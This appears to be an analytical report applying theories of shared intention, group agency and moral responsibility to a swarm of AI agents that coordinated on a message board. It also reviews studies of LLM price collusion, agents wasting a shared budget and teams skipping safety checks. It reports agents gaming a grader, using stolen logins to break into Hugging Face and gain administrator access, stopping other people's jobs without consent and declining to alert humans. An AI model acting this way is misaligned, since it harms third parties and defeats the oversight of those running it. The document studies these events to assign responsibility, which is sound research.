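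A second reply is that non-reductive theories leave their main idea unexplained. Ludwig argues that calling we-intentions a special kind of intention labels the problem without solving it. If a stranger joins you in pushing a car, you form new beliefs and now intend to push it with him, but it is hard to believe that your intention has become a different kind of mental state. Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, complains that Searle offers at best an account of collective actions. Seumas Miller (not Tuomela's co-author), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, thinks that irreducible we-intentions are neither desirable nor necessary. He replaces them with a "collective end", a goal that each person has and that they can reach only through one another's actions.

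Every theory takes something as basic, and Bratman's takes individual intention. Still, the objection is stronger against Searle than against Gilbert. Gilbert's account also has a basic notion, joint commitment, but an investigator can use it to look for open signs of readiness, demands, complaints and releases. Searle's account gives much less guidance on how to recognise a we-intention, especially in a program that calls itself "we".

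### Whether a machine can have a we-intention

Searle sets two requirements for any account of we-intentions. First, it must place all consciousness in individual minds and brains. Second, it must not make what a person intends depend on whether he is right about the world, so even a brain in a vat that only imagined other people could have a we-intention.

The first requirement rules out a group mind, but it also makes it hard for a language model to have a we-intention. Ludwig and Searle both hold that a state is mental only if it is conscious or tends to produce conscious states. Searle also argues that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his example, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding them. If these claims are right and the agents were not conscious, then none of them had a we-intention, whatever they wrote.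 They would have had no individual intentions either, so an investigator who accepts that the agents meant to break in can't use Searle's view to deny that they could have meant it together.

One could keep the structure of Searle's view and drop the claim about consciousness. An agent would then have something like a we-intention if it represented a joint activity, worked out its own part from that, and acted on it. This would be a different theory from Searle's and close to Tuomela's, which already describes the we-mode by its role in reasoning and action. Team reasoning is easier still to apply to a machine, because it is a way of solving a problem. Gilbert's account requires parties that can commit their wills, and it is an open question whether an agent that keeps its promises under pressure has a will in her sense.

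The second requirement raises a practical problem. *Searle and Collective Intentionality* objects that Searle makes social facts private, and so cuts us off from the evidence we normally use to judge whether people are acting together. Suppose a security company set up a fake message board and a script wrote every message on it. An agent that joined in could have a we-intention on Searle's view, but there would be no "we". An investigator who had only that agent's reasoning could not tell the fake board from a real group, which is a good reason to trace messages to their senders before drawing any conclusion.

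### Where the choice of theory changes the answer

The table compares the verdicts, setting aside doubts about whether machines can intend anything.

| Case | Reductive tests | Non-reductive tests |
|---|---|---|
| JAN183411, LILY and the agents that took lanes from them | Probably a shared intention, though Bratman's condition 4 is in doubt | Probably a shared intention, especially for Gilbert if they openly accepted the lanes |
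| An agent that openly accepted an assignment but didn't care whether the attack succeeded | No for Bratman, yes for Kutz if it meant to do its part | Yes for Gilbert; for Searle and Tuomela, only if it saw the task as part of what "we" were doing |
| An agent that promised to help and then silently gave up | No, once it drops the intention | Still committed for Gilbert; no for Searle and team reasoning |
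| An agent that used a posted login for its own purposes | No | No |
| Copies that form the same plan without contact | No for Bratman, possibly yes for Ludwig | No for Gilbert; each may have a we-intention for Searle |
| All 700 agents that joined the attack | Not on this evidence | Not on this evidence |

The theories agree about the coordinators and the opportunists, so an investigator can report those findings without choosing a theory. The choice matters most for the indifferent helpers. Bratman's test excludes them from the shared intention, while Gilbert's includes them if they told the others that they would do the job. Kutz's reductive test can include them too, so the disagreement is not simply between reductive and non-reductive theories. An investigator should look for messages in which an agent accepted a task, and check whether the agent also cared about the result.

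Gilbert's account still doesn't show that the agents jointly intended to damage Hugging Face, because it holds that parties are jointly committed only to what they have shown they are ready to do. The agents showed they were ready to look for information about the scorer and to break in to get it, but there is no good evidence that they agreed to do damage. KAM1196A's promise concerned an experiment on its own target program, so it isn't evidence that the agent committed itself to the attack.

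The theories also disagree about agents that leave. Suppose an agent accepted a task in an attack, came to think the attack was wrong, and stopped. On Bratman's account, it no longer shares the intention. On Gilbert's, it remains a party until the others release it, and they could rebuke it for doing the right thing. Gilbert can say that its moral duty outweighs what it owes them, but an investigator who has to establish which agents were still part of the plan on a given day needs to exclude that agent. Roth's version is a better guide for this purpose because it lets a party withdraw alone.

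## Testing whether the swarm itself is an agent

Theories of shared intention start from the members, even those like Gilbert's that add a joint commitment. The swarm itself might also have had beliefs and goals. If it did, it could have intended to harm Hugging Face even if no member did.

### Three conditions for a group agent

The best-known test comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states it in a form that covers people, robots and organisations. An agent has

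1. states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs,
2. states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals, and
3. the capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

The removal firm that employs Ruth and Sam meets all three conditions. Its order book records which houses it has to clear, it aims to clear them at a profit, and it sends out vans.

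Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and scholars of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List uses these examples to answer the objection that a firm "wants" a profit only as a figure of speech. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, the same kind of reason we have for believing in gravity.

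Dennett counts a system as an agent if we can predict it by treating it as one, whereas List takes successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold. An investigator who follows List therefore has to find out where a group keeps its beliefs and goals, and how these lead it to act.

Many groups fail the test. In October 2026, Franklin and Rachman interviewed List about AI swarms in *Q&A*. He gave the example of a crowd flowing through a public space, which may have properties that no person in it has but is not an agent. In his 2021 paper, List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public project. They may share intentions, but only the individual workers and villagers are agents. So even if JAN183411, LILY and the agents that took lanes from them shared an intention to break in, that wouldn't make them a group agent.

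A group can settle on something its members would not choose alone, without being an agent. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which language models played a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked a word from a shared list and earned a reward if its partner picked the same one. The agents saw only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them they were part of a group. Some populations settled on a word that their members disfavoured when choosing alone. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Each agent's attempts to match its partners are enough to explain the population's choice, so List's argument gives no reason to treat the population as an agent.

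A group can be more capable than its members without being an agent. List told Franklin and Rachman about a study from the 1990s in which Nicholas Miller, at the University of Maryland, invented an "aggregate student" who gave the class's most common answer to each exam question. This student scored much higher than the average real student, but it had no goals and could do nothing except hand in answers. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents on the board achieved things that no single agent of similar ability probably could have, but this is only evidence of what the agents could do together, and doesn't show that the group was itself an agent.

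### French's decision structure

A group can act on its own goals only if its decisions can be told apart from those of its members. According to Fourie, the philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an "internal decision structure", made up of a chart of who holds which position and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. Together they turn what individuals intend and do into a decision of the corporation.

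Suppose the directors of the removal firm vote to buy a rival, one of them to impress a friend and another because he wants to go home. If the meeting followed the firm's rules, the firm has decided to buy the rival, whatever the directors' private reasons. An agreement between the same people in a bar would not count as the firm's decision.

### When a group decides against its members

A decision structure can also produce decisions that most members reject. Suppose three agents find a file on a server and agree to take it only if taking it is both permitted and useful.

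| Agent | Is it permitted? | Is it useful? | Take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each agent's are consistent. Most of the agents think taking the file is permitted, and most think it is useful, but most are against taking it. Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. If the agents vote only on whether to take the file, they will leave it, although a majority rejects each possible reason for leaving it. If they vote on the two questions and then apply their rule, they will take a file that two of the three would leave.

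A group can even do what all its members reject. Suppose the group must also agree, by majority vote, that taking the file is safe, and each agent votes no on a different question. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the group takes the file, though no agent thinks it should.

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They looked for a procedure that

- works whatever consistent views the members hold,
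- gives the group a consistent view on every question,
- counts all members equally, and
- settles every question in the same way, looking only at the members' views on that question.

They showed that no procedure can do all four when the questions are linked as they are here. In the case of the three agents, if all members count equally and every question is settled in the same way, whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many agents accept it. Two accept "it is permitted", two accept "it is useful", and two accept "we should not take it". If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three statements and breaks its own rule. If two are not enough, the group rejects "it is permitted" and has to accept "it is not permitted", which only C believes. One vote must then be enough, so the group also has to accept "we should take it", which only A believes, and it would be taking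 a file that it thinks it is not permitted to take.

A group therefore has to give something up. It could let one member decide everything, leave some questions open, or settle the reasons first and let the decision follow from them, as many organisations with written policies do. If it settles the reasons first, its view on taking the file depends on its members' views about other questions. List and Pettit infer that a group can have attitudes of its own. These depend entirely on what the members think, but knowing only what each member thinks about taking the file isn't enough to tell what the group thinks about it.

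### The objection that only members act

Individualists deny that people acting together form an additional agent. For Kirk Ludwig, "Ruth and Sam moved the table" means that Ruth and Sam were each an agent of a single event, the moving of the table. It doesn't imply that the pair was a third agent. He explains organisations in a similar way. When a removal firm signs a contract, its manager signs, and her signature counts as the firm's because other people accept her in that role.

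Seumas Miller answers the dilemma more directly. In his view, a vote is a mechanism that people use together, with the shared goal of following its result. Agent B thinks the file is useless, but it wants the group to follow the procedure that all three adopted. Taking the file then serves one of B's goals, and we don't need a group mind to explain it.

Fourie describes another version of the objection, from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation shapes their intentions and carries them out. Velasquez later added that only a conscious mind literally has intentions, and that we speak of a group as if it had them, either by analogy or because the law requires it.

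List accepts that a group can't act unless some of its members do, but he denies that whatever a member brings about for the group is also the member's own action. A clerk who processes a payment without knowing it is part of a fraud helps the firm defraud someone, but the clerk has not defrauded anyone. The impossibility result supports List here, because it shows that a group's attitudes can depend on those of its members without matching them question by question.

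Ludwig and Miller can accept all of this. They would disagree with List only about whether members who follow a procedure make up a further agent, and counting votes cannot settle that. An investigator who follows Miller would focus on who adopted the procedure and why, while one who follows List would focus more on how the group is organised and whether it holds to its decisions.

Velasquez's argument is weaker for a swarm than for a company. If a language model isn't conscious, its intentions are also only "as if" intentions, so his distinction gives no reason to look for real intentions in the members rather than the swarm. It gives reason to look for them in the people who built and ran the agents.

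### Predicting a group as a single agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start with a detailed model of a group that specifies what each member decides, what each is trying to achieve, and what affects what. They then look for a simpler model in which one agent with one goal replaces several members. If the simpler model predicts the same results, they count the group as a collective agent.

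The two models must also agree when somebody changes the situation. Suppose *y* is a change to the detailed model, such as a new reward for one member. Let *ω* translate that change into the terms of the simple model, and let *τ* translate the results. The simple model is valid only if

*τ*(results of the detailed model after *y*) = results of the simple model after *ω*(*y*)

for every change that *ω* covers. This rules out a simple model that only happens to fit what the group did in the past.

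Almost anything could pass a test like this if we could choose its goal freely. We could describe a brick as an agent that values every outcome equally, since anything it does would suit that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it chooses actions differently in at least two situations.

The main example is an actor-critic, a machine-learning system in which the actor chooses an action and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get the highest score from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

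In an example with invented numbers, the first action leads to a good state 30% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Otherwise they lead to a bad state. The chance of a reward is 90% in the good state and 20% in the bad one.

| Action | Chance of a reward, which an accurate critic predicts |
|---|---|
| First | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 |
| Second | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 |

The actor chooses the second action because the critic scores it higher. A single agent that wanted the reward would choose it too. If we swap the chances of a reward in the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first action, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models always agree in this setup, so the pair is an agent that pursues the reward although neither part does. This also explains why the system has an incentive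 to manipulate the state, an incentive that earlier analysis had not found in either part alone.

They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member's rule for choosing actions stays the same whatever else changes, and the simple model keeps all the information on which the members act. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees reacts to the temperature, but its rule stays the same even if someone rewires the boiler to cool the building. A building full of such thermostats isn't an agent that wants people to be warm, because an agent with that goal would change its rule after the rewiring.

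This result is harder to apply to language models, because it isn't clear what a model's rule is. If the rule is an agent's current plan, it changes whenever the agent reads something important. If the rule is the model's whole way of turning text into actions, it normally stays fixed while the model runs. In that case the result could exclude the swarm as an agent, but it would exclude each single run for the same reason, so it wouldn't help us choose between them.

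A shared goal isn't enough to pass the test either. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the Hi-Lo game. A single agent making both choices would always pick High, but two players who each make the best reply to the other could both end up choosing Low, so modelling them as one agent can give the wrong prediction. The pair does count as one agent if each player assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Whether two agents with a shared goal form a collective agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

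### Five countries and a thousand voters

A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues shows how much depends on the rules for making decisions. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes by *q* and the world by *Q*, a citizen's benefit is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *a* and *b* describe what the citizen gains from local pollution and *d* describes the harm from the total. The researchers then reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how the votes would change.

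Next, the researchers treated each country as a single agent with a benefit formula of the same kind. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in citizens' preferences would change the country's, then tested it on 500 new examples. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect.

| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Effect on the error |
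|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | Cut by 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | Cut by 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | Raised by 9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty their best choice. The country then chooses the level of pollution with the greatest total benefit for its citizens. The model's good predictions for these countries are unsurprising, because adding up the citizens' benefit formulas gives another formula of the same kind, so each country is exactly an agent. The median vote is a better test because nothing guaranteed that a country using it would behave like one agent, and the model still predicted its behavior well.

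Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country, so the decision reflects a different person's preferences with each draw. The one-agent model did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the translation, so another one-agent model might still work. Still, the same citizens were easy to predict as one agent under two rules and hard under the third. An investigator should therefore study how a swarm makes its decisions as closely as what its members want.

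### The message board as a candidate

To make decisions, the agents on the board named "owners" for shared projects, and an agent could post a HOLD, STOP or VETO to make others wait or to call something off. Wijk and colleagues classed about 3,800 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages as coordination.

The board also gave the group something like beliefs, which changed in response to evidence, as an agent's should. On 9 July, an agent reported that its virtual computer had crashed and reset, and others wanted to know whether they could trigger a reset on purpose. When agent 53927 tested one method and never reported back, others posted warnings within about ten minutes, ending with "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT_DO_NOT_DUPLICATE_ANYONE_TEST", and agents became much more cautious. Some suspected that memory errors caused the resets, but dropped the idea when others reported counterexamples. Another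 agent later built an automatic log to study the resets.

The swarm's most important belief, that a grader would read the transcripts, was false. But individual agents held this belief themselves, so unlike the decision to take the file, it isn't an attitude of the group's own.

The goal of cheating the test also outlasted particular members. PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a successor, which gave one of the projects to a series of new owners. But this doesn't meet List's requirement that a group agent be necessary to explain what happened. The agents' individual goals explain why hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face on 11 July. A working method had appeared on the board, and nearly all of those sampled wanted information about the grader.

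French's test gives a similar result. The board had roles and rules, but no settled way to tell whether a decision was the board's. Any agent could call a hold, and others could ignore it. One agent that had gained access to a cloud computing service noted that nobody had posted a hold, and took this as permission to see what the login opened. This is closer to checking whether an action is prohibited than to carrying out a group decision.

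The veto was the nearest thing to a voting rule, since silence counted as consent. B and C could have used it to stop A from taking the file if they had enough time. But one agent allowed 40 seconds for a risky proposal, and in that time A could have taken the file before they read the message. The outcome would then have gone against two of the three, as in the dilemma, but only because they hadn't seen the proposal.

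List points out that a firm or a state can be an agent even when its members are in deep conflict over its direction. The board, however, lacked a reliable way to act on one view while its members disagreed.

The causal test is harder to apply because the investigators could only study the events afterward. The table compares those events with what we would expect if the board were one agent trying to learn how the grader worked.

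| Event | What we would expect from one agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds a way into Hugging Face | It moves effort there | Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for hours joined, and about 60% of the board's traffic soon concerned the attack |
| One part learns something useful | The other parts use it | Agents posted logins and methods, and others quickly used them |
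| An experiment would cost one part and help the rest | It runs the experiment if the total gain is large enough | Some agents took the risk, but 49903 deleted its script to protect its own chances |
| Several parts work on the same thing | They follow one plan | Agents duplicated work, ignored holds and overwrote a shared file |

The second row matters most for copies of one model. Hundreds of isolated copies might all decide to attack the same company, and we could predict their behavior well enough by treating them as one agent with that goal. But if we gave one isolated copy a login, the others would behave as before, whereas a single agent could use the login everywhere. Information did spread between agents on the board.

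The first two rows also fit a model of many separate agents that read the same board and want the same thing. List treats the fact that individual goals explain the events as evidence against a group agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues don't, because their simple model is meant to summarise a detailed one. A group could therefore pass their test and still give List no reason to call it an agent. On either test, the last two rows are evidence against the board being an agent, at least a single one made up of all its members.

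Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their method on groups of language models, but they haven't yet tried it on any. Their models also describe stable patterns of behaviour, but the agents on the board were still inventing new ways to work together on the last day of the investigation.

### What happened when the coordinators stopped

A swarm is less likely to have goals of its own if it falls apart without a few leading members. A removal firm, by contrast, can appoint a new manager when it loses one and keep clearing houses.

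The board's activity fell sharply after its main coordinators stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Many other agents stopped at the same moment, so the drop may not show that the group depended on a few individuals. Wijk and colleagues also think interest in Hugging Face faded because the attack had produced little that helped the agents fool the grader, and a single agent could give up an approach for the same reason.

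Some of the remaining agents kept working together, and on 13 July they gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages with digital keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and also signed their messages, so at least one of the board's conventions lasted longer than the agents that introduced it.

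An investigator could separate these explanations by setting up a similar board with GPT-5.6 Sol, then stopping the leading coordinators in some trials and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others. If the work collapsed only when the coordinators were stopped, it would have depended on them. If other agents took over their roles and continued the same projects, the case for a group agent would be stronger.

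The best candidate for a group agent is the team that tried to replace a target program with an easier version, a much smaller group than the whole board. When the file's owner went silent, the agent with a spare copy weighed the rule that only one agent should upload it ("Is violating single writer worse than missing?") and followed the team's own precedent. The team had rules, a record of precedents, and a goal it kept pursuing without the file's owner. It comes close to meeting both French's description and List and Pettit's conditions. But its goal was to cheat the test, so even if the team was an agent, that isn't evidence that any group agent intended to harm Hugging Face.

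### When a group can bear responsibility

A group agent isn't necessarily responsible for what it does. A dog has goals and acts on them, but we don't hold it morally responsible. List, drawing on his work with Pettit, sets three further conditions for responsibility.

1. Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond to those judgments.
2. Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make these judgments, or reasonable access to it.
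3. Control: it is able to choose between its options.

A company can meet these conditions through an ethics committee or a compliance department, as long as their judgments affect what it does. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", meaning that we can challenge it with reasons and it can answer with its own. If a group can act but doesn't meet the conditions, the harm it causes may fall into a responsibility gap.

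The board met the second condition better than the other two. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, and anyone on the board could read what the others were doing. But the moral judgments came from individual agents and were uneven. An agent using the name 38148C vetoed emailing a dataset's owner because it objected to deceiving a person. The same agent appears to have found the stolen logins and the way into Hugging Face's servers, and it did not object to breaking into the company.

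The board also had little control over its members, since they could ignore a hold. No one could answer for the board either. If Hugging Face had complained to it, any agent could have replied, but no reply would have committed the others. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents treated the board as an authority and reported problems to it instead of to a human. One of them saw a private key in some logs and called on the board for urgent containment, but no agent could make the others comply.

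## Assigning responsibility when nobody intended the outcome

The message board could not be held responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but many of the agents on it at least meant to break in. Other groups of agents cause harm that no member intends, individually or jointly. Researchers have produced such harm in experiments where agents acted as sellers, shared a budget or programmed in teams.

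### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

Competing sellers normally push prices down, because whoever charges a little less takes customers from the rest. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how profitable each action tends to be. They could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, prices stayed low for a period as punishment, then gradually rose again.

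*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports a similar experiment. Two copies of GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. They saw past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation and no hint that the rival was also a program. The experiment used two prompts, with 21 runs of each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Under the prompt that stressed profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist that owned both. They earned less under the other prompt, which mentioned that a lower price usually increases sales.

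The agents' notes help explain this. In some, agents warned against starting a price war, so Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with such a warning and resumed the run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In a later version of the paper, they found that the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) built markets with four sellers, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Lee ran 11 mixes of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four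 copies of GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and drove customers away. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning turned down as far as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers that take future profits into account and 36% above it with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. When language models competed against Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level.

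The sellers' notes may show that each intended to keep its own price high. But the harm is that buyers pay more than they would under competition, and the agents did not know what the competitive price was. They also fall short of a shared intention. An agent that holds its price because it expects its rival to do the same comes close to one of Bratman's conditions, but it knows nothing of its rival's plans, and the two have no common knowledge. On Gilbert's account they would have had to show each other that they were ready to commit, and a price is a very unclear way of doing that. (Cartel law has its own test for an agreement.)

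A single owner would have no reason to let one of its firms undercut another, so four firms that undercut each other are not behaving like one agent, even if they all charge nearly the monopoly price. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, and its rivals earned more by charging a few cents less. An investigator who blamed the agent that had profited most would therefore have missed the one that did most to raise prices.

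### A budget that nobody managed

Agents can also do harm by failing to coordinate. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person, but all of them drew on a common resource. In one of the four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget allowed 100 million.

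The table shows how much of the best possible result the agents achieved, averaged over the scenarios.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per person, and the agents can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per person, with no messages | 7% | 2% |

As teams that could exchange messages grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the agents were not simply racing one another to spend the budget. Low scores were most closely associated with spending on jobs that nobody finished. None of these agents intended the waste, since each was either trying to finish its own user's work or doing nothing.

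Some agents did act in ways that are easy to call intentional. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so proving that an agent meant to stop someone's job would not necessarily identify the cause of the group's loss.

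Paliskara and colleagues also simulated a fully booked clinic, where an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. In some scenarios, the facts showing that the patient was urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents then failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all of those facts by the end. So the group often had the knowledge it needed, but no agent acted on it.

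### Safety checks that nobody made

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. At $4,000 per treatment, that alone averages $1,080 across all 100 patients.

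With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two less capable models. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't infer from one job how a team will do on another.

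Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the finished program on real data and less often noticed that it was doing harm. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the advantage to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause diffusion of responsibility. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference only with Opus 4.7.

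The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not work reliably.

A manager handed out the work in these teams, so they were not swarms. But some of the OpenAI agents reasoned similarly when they considered alerting a human and decided it wasn't their task.

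An agent that saw the program missing sepsis cases and explained this away did not intend any deaths, but it knew about the danger. An agent that never tested the program did not know about the danger. An investigator who has ruled out intent should therefore still ask who knew about the danger and who should have known.

### Three downloads and a crash

Suppose a hospital's booking server crashes if it gets two bulk downloads at once. Three agents working for different clinics all start a bulk download of the appointment list at the same moment, and the server is down for the afternoon. None of them intended the crash, and they had never been in contact.

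Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt gave this principle its best-known statement in 1969, in order to argue against it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines an agent as *counterfactually responsible* for a harm if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Ash had no such action, because Birch and Cedar could still have crashed the server if Ash had held back. The same is true of Birch and Cedar, so nobody is counterfactually responsible and there is a responsibility gap.

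A looser test is whether the crash would have happened without Ash, given what the others actually did. None of the three is responsible by this test either. But if Cedar had not downloaded anything, both Ash and Birch would be responsible by this test, since either could have saved the server by not downloading. Cedar's download therefore excuses the other two, even though it is one more act of the same kind. This makes it hard to believe that either test captures everything we mean by responsibility.

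### What the proofs show about closing the gap

Traffic rules avoid many gaps by setting the order in which drivers act. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar decide in that order, and each can see what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov also define *second-order responsibility*, responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. An agent has this responsibility if it could have guaranteed that the gap would not arise. The table applies both definitions to every way the server can crash.

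| Who downloads | Who could have guaranteed that the server stayed up | Who is second-order responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | Nobody | Ash and Birch |
| All three | Nobody | Ash and Birch |
| Ash and Cedar | Cedar | Nobody, as there is no gap |
| Birch and Cedar | Birch and Cedar | Nobody, as there is no gap |

When all three download, Cedar decides too late to make any difference. Birch could have held back, and then Cedar would have been responsible for any crash. Ash could also have held back, and then Birch and Cedar would have been responsible. So both Ash and Birch are second-order responsible, and Cedar is not.

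Second-order responsibility can also have gaps. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for those gaps, and higher orders continue the same way. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, and together could have avoided the harm, then somebody is responsible at some order up to *n*.

This guarantees that someone can be named as responsible, but the responsibility gets weaker at each step. Ash and Birch are responsible for leaving nobody to blame, not for the crash itself. The proof also assumes that each agent knows everything the earlier ones did, but on the Hugging Face board, agents acted many times, in no set order, and had read different messages.

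Having agents decide in turn does not always help at the first step either. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows this with clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a board and then the governor must both support the petition. The governor can't overrule a board that refuses, but might also have refused if the board had agreed. Neither could guarantee that the prisoner would live, so neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution of an innocent person.

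Most people would blame the board, because its vote made the execution certain. If the three downloads happen one after another, the same reasoning makes Birch responsible, because the crash became certain when Birch joined Ash. If they happen simultaneously, we can't use this reasoning to assign responsibility, because no single download is enough to crash the server.

Checking a large system for gaps in advance is also hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₃-complete when a formula describes the system. Computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution.

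A designer can also close the gap by changing who controls what. If one company controls both Ash and Birch, it can guarantee that the server stays up by having neither download, so it is responsible for every crash. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, look for arrangements in which at least *k* agents are responsible for every harm. They prove that if any division of control achieves this, a division among just *k* agents does too.

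Two agents could be responsible in the download case if Cedar's decision fell to Ash when Ash had held back, and to Birch when Ash had downloaded. Ash could then keep the server up by holding back on both its own decision and Cedar's. Birch could also keep it up by holding back on every decision that fell to it.

Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient method for finding such arrangements, but it needs a map of every situation the agents could reach. If each agent makes one yes-or-no decision in turn, three agents have 7 decision points (1 + 2 + 4), and 30 agents have more than a billion. The method therefore suits small systems designed in advance, and it can't repair a swarm that has already done harm.

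### Blame by degree

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define degrees of blame as well as intention. Roughly, an agent is blameworthy to the extent that its action made the harm more likely, in its own estimate, than an alternative would have:

degree of blame = (probability of harm if it acts − probability of harm if it doesn't) × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *c* is the extra cost of the alternative, and *N* sets how much that cost should count as an excuse. If the difference in probability is negative, the degree of blame is zero.

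Suppose Ash would lose nothing by waiting, so the second factor is 1, and Ash thinks each of the others will independently download with probability *p*. Ash's download matters only if exactly one of them also downloads, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Ash's estimate *p* | Chance of a crash if Ash downloads | Chance of a crash if Ash waits | Ash's degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
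| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This fills the gap as long as the agents were unsure about one another. But an agent certain that the others will download gets no blame, and if all three are certain, nobody does. The measure would assign especially little blame to agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face late, after seeing that hundreds of others were already taking part. They would still deserve blame for any extra damage they caused.

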